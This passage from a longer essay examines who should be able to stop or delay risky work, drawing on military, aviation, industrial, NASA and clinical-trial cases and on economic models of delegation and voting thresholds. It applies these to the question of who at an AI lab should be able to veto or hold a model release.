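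Removing the captain's authority to fire would therefore probably not have saved the airliner. His freedom to act mattered more earlier that morning, when he pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters and put his crew in a battle. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had thought the aircraft was not a threat, but he did not stop the Vincennes from firing.

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone. Controllers aboard a radar plane were supposed to keep track of friendly aircraft and had been in contact with the helicopters, but they did not warn the fighter pilots about them. The lead pilot flew past, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied only that he could see two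 helicopters, which the lead pilot took as agreement.

Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, examined the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He attributed it partly to "practical drift", the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for the whole operation, but each unit finds some of them awkward and develops its own way of working. These new habits seem safe because nothing goes wrong while the units rarely depend on one another. When an unusual situation makes the units depend on one another, each expects the others to follow rules they stopped following long ago.

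In northern Iraq, the written orders required fighters to check the zone before any other aircraft entered, but by then Army helicopters routinely entered first. That day the helicopters were also using a different radio frequency from the fighters and the wrong identification code for the zone. The fighter pilots had little training in telling one helicopter from another. Failures of information and training contributed, but so did latitude, because units had informally changed rules that others relied on for safety.

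Stricter rules might not have prevented the drift. Snook warns that organisations often respond to an accident by tightening procedures, which people then find even less practical and gradually stop following. A lab could drift in the same way if evaluators approved launches assuming that another team would watch for misuse, while that team had quietly cut back its checks to keep up with its workload.

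Both shootdowns are poor evidence against letting a safety team delay a release. The people who fired had the authority to take an irreversible action, which is more like releasing a model than delaying one. Carlson and the radar plane's controllers each knew something that should have stopped the attack. On carrier flight decks and firing ranges, by contrast, even junior people may call a halt. Disasters are also a biased sample, because investigators seldom study a captain who correctly holds fire.

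### Why nuclear weapons are different

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to mission command. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always work when someone with legitimate authority orders their use, and must never be usable otherwise. Steps towards one goal often undermine the other. If only Washington can unlock the weapons, a rogue officer can't fire them, but an enemy who destroys Washington may also disable them. Giving the codes to commanders in the field removes that weakness but makes unauthorised use easier.

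US President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. He accepted a greater risk of unauthorised use so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing him.

The two-person rule reduces the danger of unauthorised use at lower levels. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. Either officer can refuse, so the Air Force enables crews elsewhere to launch the same missiles if a launch is authorised.

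Labs face a milder version of the dilemma. Delaying a model for three days has drawbacks, but it rarely leaves a country unable to respond to an attack. A lab can therefore give veto power to more people than a nuclear force can. The case for requiring two people's approval is strongest for irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights.

However, the two-person rule applies only to carrying out an order. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the launch crews check only that the order is genuine. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

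## What happens when ordinary workers can stop the work?

On American military firing ranges, anyone who sees something unsafe may call a cease-fire, whatever their rank, and everyone must stop shooting at once. Someone checks the range, and shooting usually resumes a few minutes later. Many civilian employers have a similar rule, called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a task they believe is unsafe.

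The rule is easy to defend on a range because a mistaken call does little harm. In the earlier formula, *D* is a few minutes of lost training and *H* may be somebody's life, so even a tiny probability of an accident justifies a halt. The caller also needs no expertise to see that someone has walked in front of the targets.

### The flight deck

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea*, found much the same rule on two American carriers, which they followed through training and across the Pacific. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had both the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations in the right circumstances, without asking a superior first. Events on a flight deck can happen too quickly to appeal through a chain of command. Officers might review or criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not penalise a sailor for being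 wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

Sailors had a lot of help noticing trouble. Before each landing, crews set the four engines controlling the cables that catch the aircraft, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening for a wrong setting. By April 1987, crews on the USS Enterprise had handled 250,000 of these landings with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Crews also trained constantly. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

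Without a count of how often sailors suspended flights and how often they were right to, nobody can separate the effect of letting sailors suspend flights from that of the training and cross-checking. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, but over those decades it also got better aircraft and safer decks.

*Organizing for Reliability* adds that this research covered parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. Rochlin and colleagues saw this difference in the Navy, which they described as a "can-do" organisation that was visibly reluctant to admit it wasn't ready until the situation had become dangerous. A junior sailor could stop a landing but couldn't keep an unprepared ship in port, and releasing a model is more like sending the ship to sea.

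### Toyota's cord

Toyota's andon cord is probably the most famous stop-work device. A worker on the assembly line who notices a defect pulls it. This usually doesn't stop the line, though people often say it does. The pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light, while the line keeps moving to the next fixed position, where one work cycle ends. A team leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to solve the problem and cancel the stop. If the leader can't, the line stops at that position (Lean Blog, 2026, citing Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*).

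Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) gives Toyota's own reasons for the delay, which are to allow the supervisor time to fix the problem and to keep the workstations in step if the line halts.

Pulling the cord therefore calls for help, and the line stops if nobody deals with the defect in time. This means the worker doesn't have to prove that the defect is serious or win an argument with a manager.

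Toyota employs team leaders to answer these calls. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) describes a visit to one plant that had roughly one team leader for every eight workers, where help arrived within seconds. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that team leaders stay free to respond and use quiet periods to investigate what caused earlier calls.

Other companies have installed the cord and found that workers rarely pull it. The BBC reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it about 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Lean Blog (2007) treats use of the cord as a measure of trust between workers and managers. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the plants or the number of defects, but neither is likely to explain a thousandfold difference.

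### The Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 people. The well leaked nearly 5 million barrels of oil over 87 days, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011). BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton all had stop-work programmes.

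The crew was preparing to leave the well and needed to know whether the cement at the bottom would hold. So far, heavy drilling mud had been pressing down on the oil and gas. A negative pressure test imitates conditions after the rig has gone (Chemical Safety Board, 2016). The crew removes some of the mud and seals off the bottom of the well from the weight of the fluid above. If the cement is sound, the pressure should then stay at zero.

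Pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, although no fluid flowed from a second pipe. The men on the rig accepted a harmless explanation for the reading and declared the test a success. They went on removing mud, and the rig exploded less than two hours later.

A federal investigation listed the failure to stop work among the contributing causes of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. But EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon* reports that the investigators found no evidence that the crew knew about the multiple anomalies of those two days. Fear of the boss may have kept some people quiet, but the simpler explanation is that the crew thought the well had passed its test and didn't realise they were in danger, so permission to stop work didn't help them.

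A BP engineer who might have recognised the danger was visiting the Deepwater Horizon rig on the day of the blowout. The presidential commission on the spill found that nobody had asked him about the odd pressure test result, and said the blowout might never have happened if someone had consulted him or an engineer on shore (reported in Claims Journal, 2011). The National Academies noted that the rig was sending data ashore, but apparently nobody in authority there had to examine the test results before work continued. Everyone on the rig could stop the work, but they didn't need an outside expert's approval to continue. The option to stop did not prevent the blowout, but a compulsory second review of the raw pressure readings might have.

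### Columbia

In January 2003, NASA engineers suspected that the space shuttle Columbia was in danger. A large piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch, and they could not tell from the film how badly the wing was damaged. They wanted the military to photograph it in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. Investigators counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to learn about the damage, according to their account, which Spaceflight Now reproduces. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

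Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers analysing the strike, had asked colleagues whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. When he learned there would be no pictures, he drafted an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, according to The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003).

NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this was not true in practice. Managers had asked engineers to show that images of the shuttle's wing were mandatory, so the engineers had to prove the wing was dangerous before they could get a picture of it. The board thought managers should instead have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

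The engineers had also sent their main request through their own department rather than to the mission's managers, who took it for a wish, not an operational need. Some engineers told investigators they had feared ridicule. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the management meeting. The safety staff present, who depended on the shuttle programme for funding, said little. Linda Ham, who chaired that meeting, was due to help manage the next launch, which her own programme's rules would have delayed if the foam had turned out to be a serious problem.

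The right to call a halt might not have helped these engineers much. They had concluded from their analysis that the foam posed no threat to the flight, partly because they relied on a computer model that nobody had tested on debris near that size. They needed the power to get better information, such as a photograph, which would have taken little effort to obtain. In the case of the leaky toxin filter, the equivalent is a right to call in a toxicologist. If the evaluator may stop the launch only after proving that the seven answers are dangerous, but can't get an expert to read them, the evaluator is in much the same position as Rocha.

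### An authority outside the programme

NASA had already tried once to make its safety staff independent. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office without giving it that authority, and safety work continued to depend on the programmes for funding. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, effectively a veto.

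The Columbia board called the third key imperfect and proposed a broader technical authority. This body would set the engineering requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

By 2005 NASA had given this authority to individual engineers called warrant holders, each in charge of a system or a technical field. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) found that managers praised them in public, while others complained privately about how long they took. After about a year, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. That put it closer to the people doing the work, but also to their bosses.

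NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later arrangement with three authorities, for engineering, safety and health, which are not funded by the programmes they oversee. If an authority refuses to waive one of its requirements, the programme must comply unless it wins an appeal. On other matters, an authority can record a dissent and escalate the dispute, if necessary to NASA's administrator. During the dispute, the programme can generally proceed "at risk" after informing the next level of management.

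So the authority is strong when a rule already exists and much weaker when the danger is new. Suppose a lab required its toxin filter to block 95 per cent of attempts. An evaluator with NASA's powers could refuse to waive the requirement, and the release would wait for an appeal. Without a set threshold, the evaluator could only send a dissent to superiors while the release went ahead.

Griffin soon faced such a dispute. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objection but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely that July. One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly, but the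 objectors had reached the person making the decision, and everyone knew who he was.

NASA's habits changed less than its rules. Critics of the effort to return the shuttle to flight wrote in observations published by SpaceRef that leaders had concentrated on the board's specific recommendations and missed chances to address the agency's dysfunctional behaviour. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule developed faults while carrying two astronauts to the space station. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes witnesses' accounts of yelling in meetings, safety engineers berated on muted microphones and managers who ignored dissent. Scientific American reports that staff outside NASA's commercial crew programme and Boeing felt particularly excluded. NASA still sided with the objectors and brought the capsule home empty, but the experience may have made some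 of them less willing to object next time.

### Committees that watch drug trials

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. This prevents bias, but it also means that doctors may not notice that the drug is killing their patients. Sponsors therefore appoint a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians, who see the results for each group during the trial. The committee's main job is to advise the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor can legally refuse, but it would have a hard time explaining to regulators why it had ignored a warning of harm.

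The committee and the sponsor agree in advance on how strong the evidence must be, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a committee checks a useless drug five times, using a test with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 per cent. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common remedy, requires far stronger evidence at early checks than at later ones. With five evenly spaced checks, the first requires a result that chance alone would produce about 5 times in a million, while the last requires one that chance would produce about 4 times in 100. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the drug seems to be doing harm, since waiting for certainty would mean more deaths.

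The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed why someone has to monitor results across many patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs such as encainide and flecainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting to save lives. In April 1989, on the advice of their monitoring board, the trial's investigators stopped giving patients these two drugs. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. A doctor with a few of these patients could not have seen the pattern, because some people die after heart attacks whatever they take.

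Stopping early can also exaggerate a result. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. The treatments looked considerably better in the trials that stopped early, partly because trials are more likely to stop during a lucky streak. Similarly, an evaluator who raises the alarm after an unusually bad run of tests can overestimate how often a model fails. Seven failures in 40 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9 to 32 per cent, even if the attempts were a fair sample.

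### How often people stop, and how often they are right

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a workplace where people often stop work. During three months at a water company, one researcher rode along with six repair crews. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, usually because that crew was larger, had better equipment or had more of its shift left. Nobody asked them to justify handing over a job, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision. New operators learned when to do it as an ordinary part of the trade.

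Safety checklists rarely had this effect. All but one of the crews said that some items were impossible to comply with, but they carried on because the next crew would have had the same problem. The one checklist requirement that did stop a job was for a rail observer beside a railway line, which someone could arrange. Crews also kept going when a job was urgent and no replacement was available. The study covered only ten operators and did not measure whether handing over jobs prevented accidents. Still, the researchers' explanation fits the earlier conclusion of *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) that stopping depends on circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness.

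Airlines have better data on how often workers don't use their authority to stop. A pilot whose aircraft is too fast or too high near the runway should abandon the landing and try again, and many airlines promise not to blame pilots who do. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots abandoned only about 3 per cent of such approaches. Nearly all the pilots who continued landed without trouble, so pilots learn to see the rule as too cautious. Clear criteria and a promise of no blame evidently aren't enough to make people follow a rule when ignoring it almost always turns out fine.

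The best experiment on calls for help comes from hospitals. In the MERIT trial (Hillman et al., 2005), 12 of 23 Australian hospitals introduced emergency teams that any staff member could call to a deteriorating patient. Calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was about the same in both groups. Staff often failed to call even when a patient met the written criteria, and the other hospitals also improved over the same period, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

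Training people to be assertive has a weak record too. Havinga and colleagues cite studies in which it made aircrew more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but reviews of the wider training programmes had not found that they improved safety. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up, and those who attended were no more likely than the control group to challenge colleagues in a simulated operation. Part of the difficulty may be that each worker assumes somebody else will speak, a bystander effect that a safety consultant blames in Safety+Health.

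None of this research shows what share of stops are justified. A rise in calls may mean that there is more danger, or only that workers are more willing to report it. Amy Edmondson found in the 1990s that hospital units with better leadership reported more drug errors, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to admit them. A lab that judged its safety team by how few holds it imposed could therefore conclude that its models were safe when staff were just not reporting problems.

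### Would it work in a lab?

The evaluator with the toxin filter is in a situation more like that of the Deepwater Horizon crew than that of a soldier on a firing range, because the result is ambiguous and someone will have a plausible reason to discount it. Giving every employee the right to stop the launch would do little if none of them recognised the problem, so someone who understands toxins has to read the seven answers.

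Drug trials reveal hidden dangers by comparing deaths in two groups. A lab can borrow part of this method by deciding before testing how often a filter is allowed to fail, comparing the new model with an older one, and agreeing how many attempts it needs to draw a conclusion. But it has no interim count of poisonings, and having one would mean a disaster had already happened. Agreed thresholds also don't catch dangers that nobody has thought to measure, such as the flattery that bothered the GPT-4o testers.

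The harm from a bad model release would fall mostly on outsiders, so lab workers have less personal reason to speak up. Personal danger isn't a reliable motive, though, since the men on the Deepwater Horizon were in danger and still didn't stop the work. Members of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee are in no danger, yet they do stop trials. It is their specific job, they see the evidence, and they gain nothing if the trial continues. Lab evaluators have the job and much of the evidence, but many also own shares in the company.

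Toyota's cord may be the easiest arrangement to copy, because a launch date can serve as the fixed position. An evaluator who reported a problem 36 hours before launch would not immediately delay it. A toxicologist and an engineer would be called in, and the launch would stop only if they had not solved the problem by the deadline. For that to work, the lab would need to keep these specialists available, as Toyota does with its team leaders, and someone other than the manager of the launch would have to decide whether the problem was solved.

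A lab would still lack Toyota's practice at stopping work. Toyota's workers pull the cord thousands of times a week, so they quickly learn what happens to people who pull it, and no single pull attracts much attention. A lab has only a handful of major launches a year, so an evaluator who stopped one might be the first person there to do it.

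## When is a veto better delegated than kept at the top?

A lab has too few major launches to learn by trial and error who should be able to stop one. Economists and philosophers have studied the question with simplified mathematical models, which let them vary one factor at a time, such as the number of approvals a decision needs. Their results support delegating some powers to stop or change a release, but give less support to letting any one of many people veto it.

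### Formal and real authority

A chief executive who has the right to refuse any launch, but no time to read the test results, will usually accept whatever the staff recommend. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. Someone can have formal authority without real authority for other reasons too, as OpenAI's directors did in November 2023, but they concentrate on cases where a superior has to rely on a subordinate who knows more.

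In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that neither person would pick one without knowing more, but each can spend time learning how the projects differ. A superior who learns this picks their own favourite. If only the subordinate learns it, the superior accepts the subordinate's favourite, because it is on average better than doing nothing.

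Let *B* be the value to the superior of their own favourite, and *α* the fraction of *B* they can expect from the subordinate's. If the superior finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the superior can expect, before counting the cost of investigating:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

The subordinate's work affects the outcome only when the superior has found out nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. If the subordinate's preferred option is worth *b* to them, the reward for working a little harder is proportional to (1 − *E*) × *b*. The more often the superior knows enough to overrule the subordinate, the less reason the subordinate has to investigate.

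This effect can be large enough that a superior gains by knowing less. Suppose *α* is 0.9 and the subordinate's cost of effort leads them to choose *e* = 1 − *E*. A superior who is informed 60 per cent of the time gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.74, of *B*. One who is informed only 20 per cent of the time gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.78, and spends less time investigating.

Giving the subordinate formal authority raises the reward for effort to (1 − *βE*) × *b*, where *β* is the fraction of *b* the subordinate can expect from the superior's preferred option. If *β* is 0.5 and the superior still investigates enough to be informed 60 per cent of the time (*E* = 0.6), the subordinate's *e* rises from 0.4 to 0.7. In exchange, the superior has to accept the subordinate's choice even when the superior knows of an option they like better.

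An evaluator who expects the chief executive to reach their own conclusion about the toxin filter therefore has less reason to spend the night running 400 more attempts. But Aghion and Tirole point out that closer monitoring makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement. Leadership can check that the evaluator ran the required tests without discouraging them, as long as it doesn't replace the evaluator's judgement of what the results mean.

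Formal authority also affects what people report. Subordinates whose interests differ enough from their superior's may withhold early findings that the superior could use to overrule them. An evaluator with a secure veto can share a tentative concern more freely.

Deadlines shift real authority too. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior with little time investigates less and is more likely to accept a proposal as it stands. With 36 hours left, much therefore depends on who writes the recommendation. If the product team writes it, the deadline favours a launch, even though the chief executive's formal powers have not changed.

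### Delegating or asking for advice

If leadership keeps the decision and asks the evaluator for advice, an evaluator who wants a slightly different outcome has a reason to exaggerate, and leadership, knowing this, will discount the advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a superior does better to delegate than to ask, as long as the conflict of interest is small relative to the superior's own uncertainty. Under that condition, the subordinate's bias does less harm than vague advice would.

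The standard illustration uses a scale from 0 to 1, which could represent the strictness of a model's safeguards. Only the evaluator knows which level leadership would want if it had all the facts, and every level is equally likely. The evaluator prefers a level that is stricter by *x*. Leadership's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it would have wanted.

If leadership delegates, it loses *x*² every time. If it decides with no information, it picks 0.5 and loses 1/12 (about 0.083) on average.

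Now let *x* be 0.1 and suppose leadership asks for advice. The evaluator can't credibly give an exact number, because leadership would expect it to be inflated. They can credibly say only whether the right level is below or above 0.3. Leadership then picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right level is exactly 0.3, the evaluator wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so they have no reason to misreport which side of 0.3 the right level is on. Leadership's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. If it delegated, it would lose only 0.1², or 0.01.

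In general, advice can distinguish at most *N* ranges, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*x* is less than 1. The average loss from the most informative advice is:

1/(12*N*²) + *x*²(*N*² − 1)/3

When *N* is 2 or more, the loss from advice is always greater than *x*², so delegation is better. When *N* is 1, the advice carries no information and the loss is 1/12, so delegation is better as long as *x* is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.29. Leadership can therefore do better by letting an evaluator choose the safeguards, even when the evaluator wants them stricter than leadership does by more than a quarter of the scale.

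Dessein also found that a superior who delegates but keeps the right to reject the subordinate's choice is usually worse off, unless their interests conflict severely. This is an argument, based entirely on leadership's own interests, against letting leadership override the evaluator freely.

The model's main limitation here is that it measures the evaluator's bias only against leadership's interests. If leadership gives too little weight to harm outside the company, a "biased" evaluator may be closer to what the public wants, and the public could gain from delegation even when leadership loses.

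A launch is also often a yes-or-no decision, and Dessein's result is much weaker for such decisions. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) models a superior who must accept or reject a project. If the superior has no information and the expert's bias is small, the superior follows the expert's recommendation anyway, so advice and delegation have the same result. If the bias is large enough to make the advice worthless, the superior does better by keeping the decision.

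Advice works better than delegation when the superior has information of their own. The superior can act on their own evidence when it is strong and follow the expert when it is inconclusive. A chief executive who knows about a second safeguard is in this position. The advantage comes from letting the expert say more than yes or no, so an evaluator should be able to report "probably safe, but I'd want a toxicologist to look".

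Garfagnini and colleagues found that advice also beats a vote in which both people must agree to accept a project. An expert who is keen on the project is more willing to vote for it than to recommend it, because the other person can still block it. If a product lead relies on the safety officer to catch mistakes, requiring both to sign off on a launch may therefore result in less careful review than it appears to.

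The case for delegation is therefore stronger for the power to require changes than for the power to veto. How strict to make a filter and how many users to admit are matters of degree, like the decisions in Dessein's model. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) concludes that when one side can refuse a proposal, both sides do better under some conditions if the proposer offers a range of options instead of just one. A safety officer who could choose between a full launch and several smaller ones might have less reason to refuse outright.

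Advice can also work better than Dessein's model predicts. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found that a decision-maker may prefer advice when unsure which way the expert leans. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), managers chose among three projects, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. Their interests matched in three situations and clashed in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched, and distorted their messages mainly when interests clashed. Managers often kept authority, and those who delegated ruled out more projects when a clash was more likely.

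These workers already had the information, whereas an evaluator has to go and find it. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes how advice can fail in that case. The adviser learns nothing because the boss won't listen, which leaves the boss with no reason to listen, and neither can fix this alone. Delegation avoids this problem in that model, which is probably the best theoretical reason to give an evaluator some power over a yes-or-no launch decision.

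### How many objections should stop a release?

Several people usually review a launch, and a lab has to decide how many of them must object to stop it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, showed that requiring more approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. If *n* reviewers each approve a project with probability *p*, independently of one another, and it needs at least *k* approvals, its chance of acceptance is:

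Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*. The best *k* depends on how common bad projects are, how much harm they do and how often reviewers make each kind of mistake.

Suppose ten reviewers independently examine every release, and each flags a safe release 5 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody flags a safe release is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9 per cent, so if one flag is enough to stop a release, the lab stops 40.1 per cent of its safe releases. The chance of exactly one flag is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 31.5 per cent, so requiring two flags reduces the share stopped to 8.6 per cent.

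For an unsafe release, the chance of no flags is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 per cent. The chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹, or 0.16 per cent, and of exactly two is 45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸, or 1.06 per cent. Requiring three flags therefore misses 1.23 per cent of unsafe releases.

Suppose 5 in every 100 releases are unsafe, and an unsafe release does 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. Measured in delays, the three-flag rule's expected loss per 100 releases is 95 × 0.0115 from false alarms plus 5 × 0.0123 × 100 from misses, or 7.2 in total. The table gives the same calculation for other rules and levels of harm.

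| Flags needed to stop | Safe releases stopped | Unsafe releases missed | Cost per 100 releases, harm = 100 delays | Harm = 1,000 delays | Harm = 10,000 delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.1% | 0.01% | 38.2 | 38.6 | **43.4** |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.17% | 9.0 | **16.6** | 92.1 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% | **7.2** | 62.6 | 615.8 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 27.5 | 273.9 | 2,738 |

The rule with the lowest expected loss requires three flags when harm is 100 times as bad as a delay, two at 1,000 times and one at 10,000 times. The number drops from three to two at a ratio of about 134, and from two to one at about 3,800. Letting any one of the ten reviewers veto a release makes sense only above that second ratio.

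The order of review also matters. If each reviewer sees only what the previous one has approved, a project that fails early takes none of the later reviewers' time. But Sah and Stiglitz note that this arrangement causes the longest delays for projects that pass. With 36 hours left, all ten reviewers would need to work at the same time.

### One reviewer against nine

The 40 per cent false-alarm rate is an instance of the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). When any member of a group can act alone, the person who misjudges the situation most is the most likely to act, even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless. In one of the paper's examples, nineteen nations decide against cooling the planet with aerosols, and the twentieth goes ahead.

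People who can each block something are in the same position "with merely the sign reversed", as Bostrom and colleagues put it. They cite the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. If each of *N* people would wrongly block a good launch with probability *f*, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

With *f* at 5 per cent, ten people who each hold a veto would block 40 per cent of good launches, and fifty would block 92 per cent. A rule that let every employee veto a launch would stop nearly all good launches, even if each employee judged 95 per cent of them correctly.

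Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone with this power should imagine being the only person who wants to use it, and ask what everyone else's judgement implies. In the example of the ten reviewers, the odds that a release is unsafe are 1 to 19 before anyone looks. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.60/0.05, or 12, so a reviewer who knows only about their own flag should put the chance of danger at 39 per cent. Each reviewer who passes the release multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. With one flag and nine passes, the chance of danger is about 1 in 3,800, compared with 1 in 20 before anyone looked.

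But the nine passes count for this much only if all nine reviewers looked for the same danger. In the case of the leaky toxin filter, the others may never have tried breaking the request into small steps, in which case their passes are almost no evidence against the leak. Suppose each unsafe release has one flaw that only one of the ten reviewers can spot. That reviewer flags the release 60 per cent of the time, and the other nine each flag it at their usual rate of 5 per cent. A one-flag rule then misses 25 per cent of unsafe releases, and a two-flag rule misses 75 per cent. Requiring a second objection makes sense among people who do the same job, but it can block a warning from the only specialist able to spot the flaw.

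The curse also predicts too many objections, but the engineers who worried about Columbia and the pilots who continued bad landings objected too little. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may historically have done more good than harm, a point that the forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes further. They answer that other pressures may have held people back so strongly that the curse brought unilateral action closer to the right level. A lab whose staff are afraid to object may likewise need a lower threshold than the calculated one.

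Competing labs face the unilateralist's curse in its original form, because the most optimistic of ten labs can release something that the other nine held back. Sah and Stiglitz observe that an economy of many firms resembles an organisation that accepts a project as soon as any one unit approves it. Inside a single lab, by contrast, ten vetoes may stop too many good launches.

### When everyone relies on the same test

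All these calculations assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on one test that misses a tenth of unsafe releases, no voting rule can get the overall miss rate below 10 per cent, because nobody flags those releases. The miss rate becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × the old rate, which is 10.01 per cent if one flag is enough and 10.15 per cent if the rule requires two.

When harm counts as much as 1,000 delays, the two-flag rule still has the lowest loss of the voting rules, but that loss rises from the equivalent of 16.6 delays per 100 releases to about 516. Adding a hundred more reviewers who used the same test would hardly reduce it. A different test that revealed half of the hidden dangers would cut it to about 266. Even delaying every release long enough to examine it with a sound test would lose less than relying on the vote, since the only loss would be one delay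 for each of the 95 safe releases.

OpenAI's launch checks for the GPT-4o update did not cover sycophancy, so ten people reading the same results could all have approved it. The testers' doubts were valuable because they came from using the model.

### What a short hold changes

Suppose a three-day hold is a tenth as damaging as the full delay that a veto causes, and the lab can always find out during the hold whether the release is safe. Harm that is 100 times as damaging as a full delay is then 1,000 times as damaging as a hold, so the least damaging threshold falls from three flags to two. If the hold were a hundredth as damaging as a full delay, one flag would be enough.

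But no investigation is that reliable, and a lab that replaced its veto with a hold could end up worse off. The lab could use both. Three flags could still stop the release for the full delay, while exactly two would trigger a three-day hold. If the harm from an unsafe release is as bad as 100 delays, the extra holds on safe releases add the equivalent of 95 × 0.0746 × 0.1, or about 0.7 delays per 100 releases. The unsafe releases that get exactly two flags would otherwise do harm equivalent to 5 × 0.0106 × 100, or about 5.3 delays.

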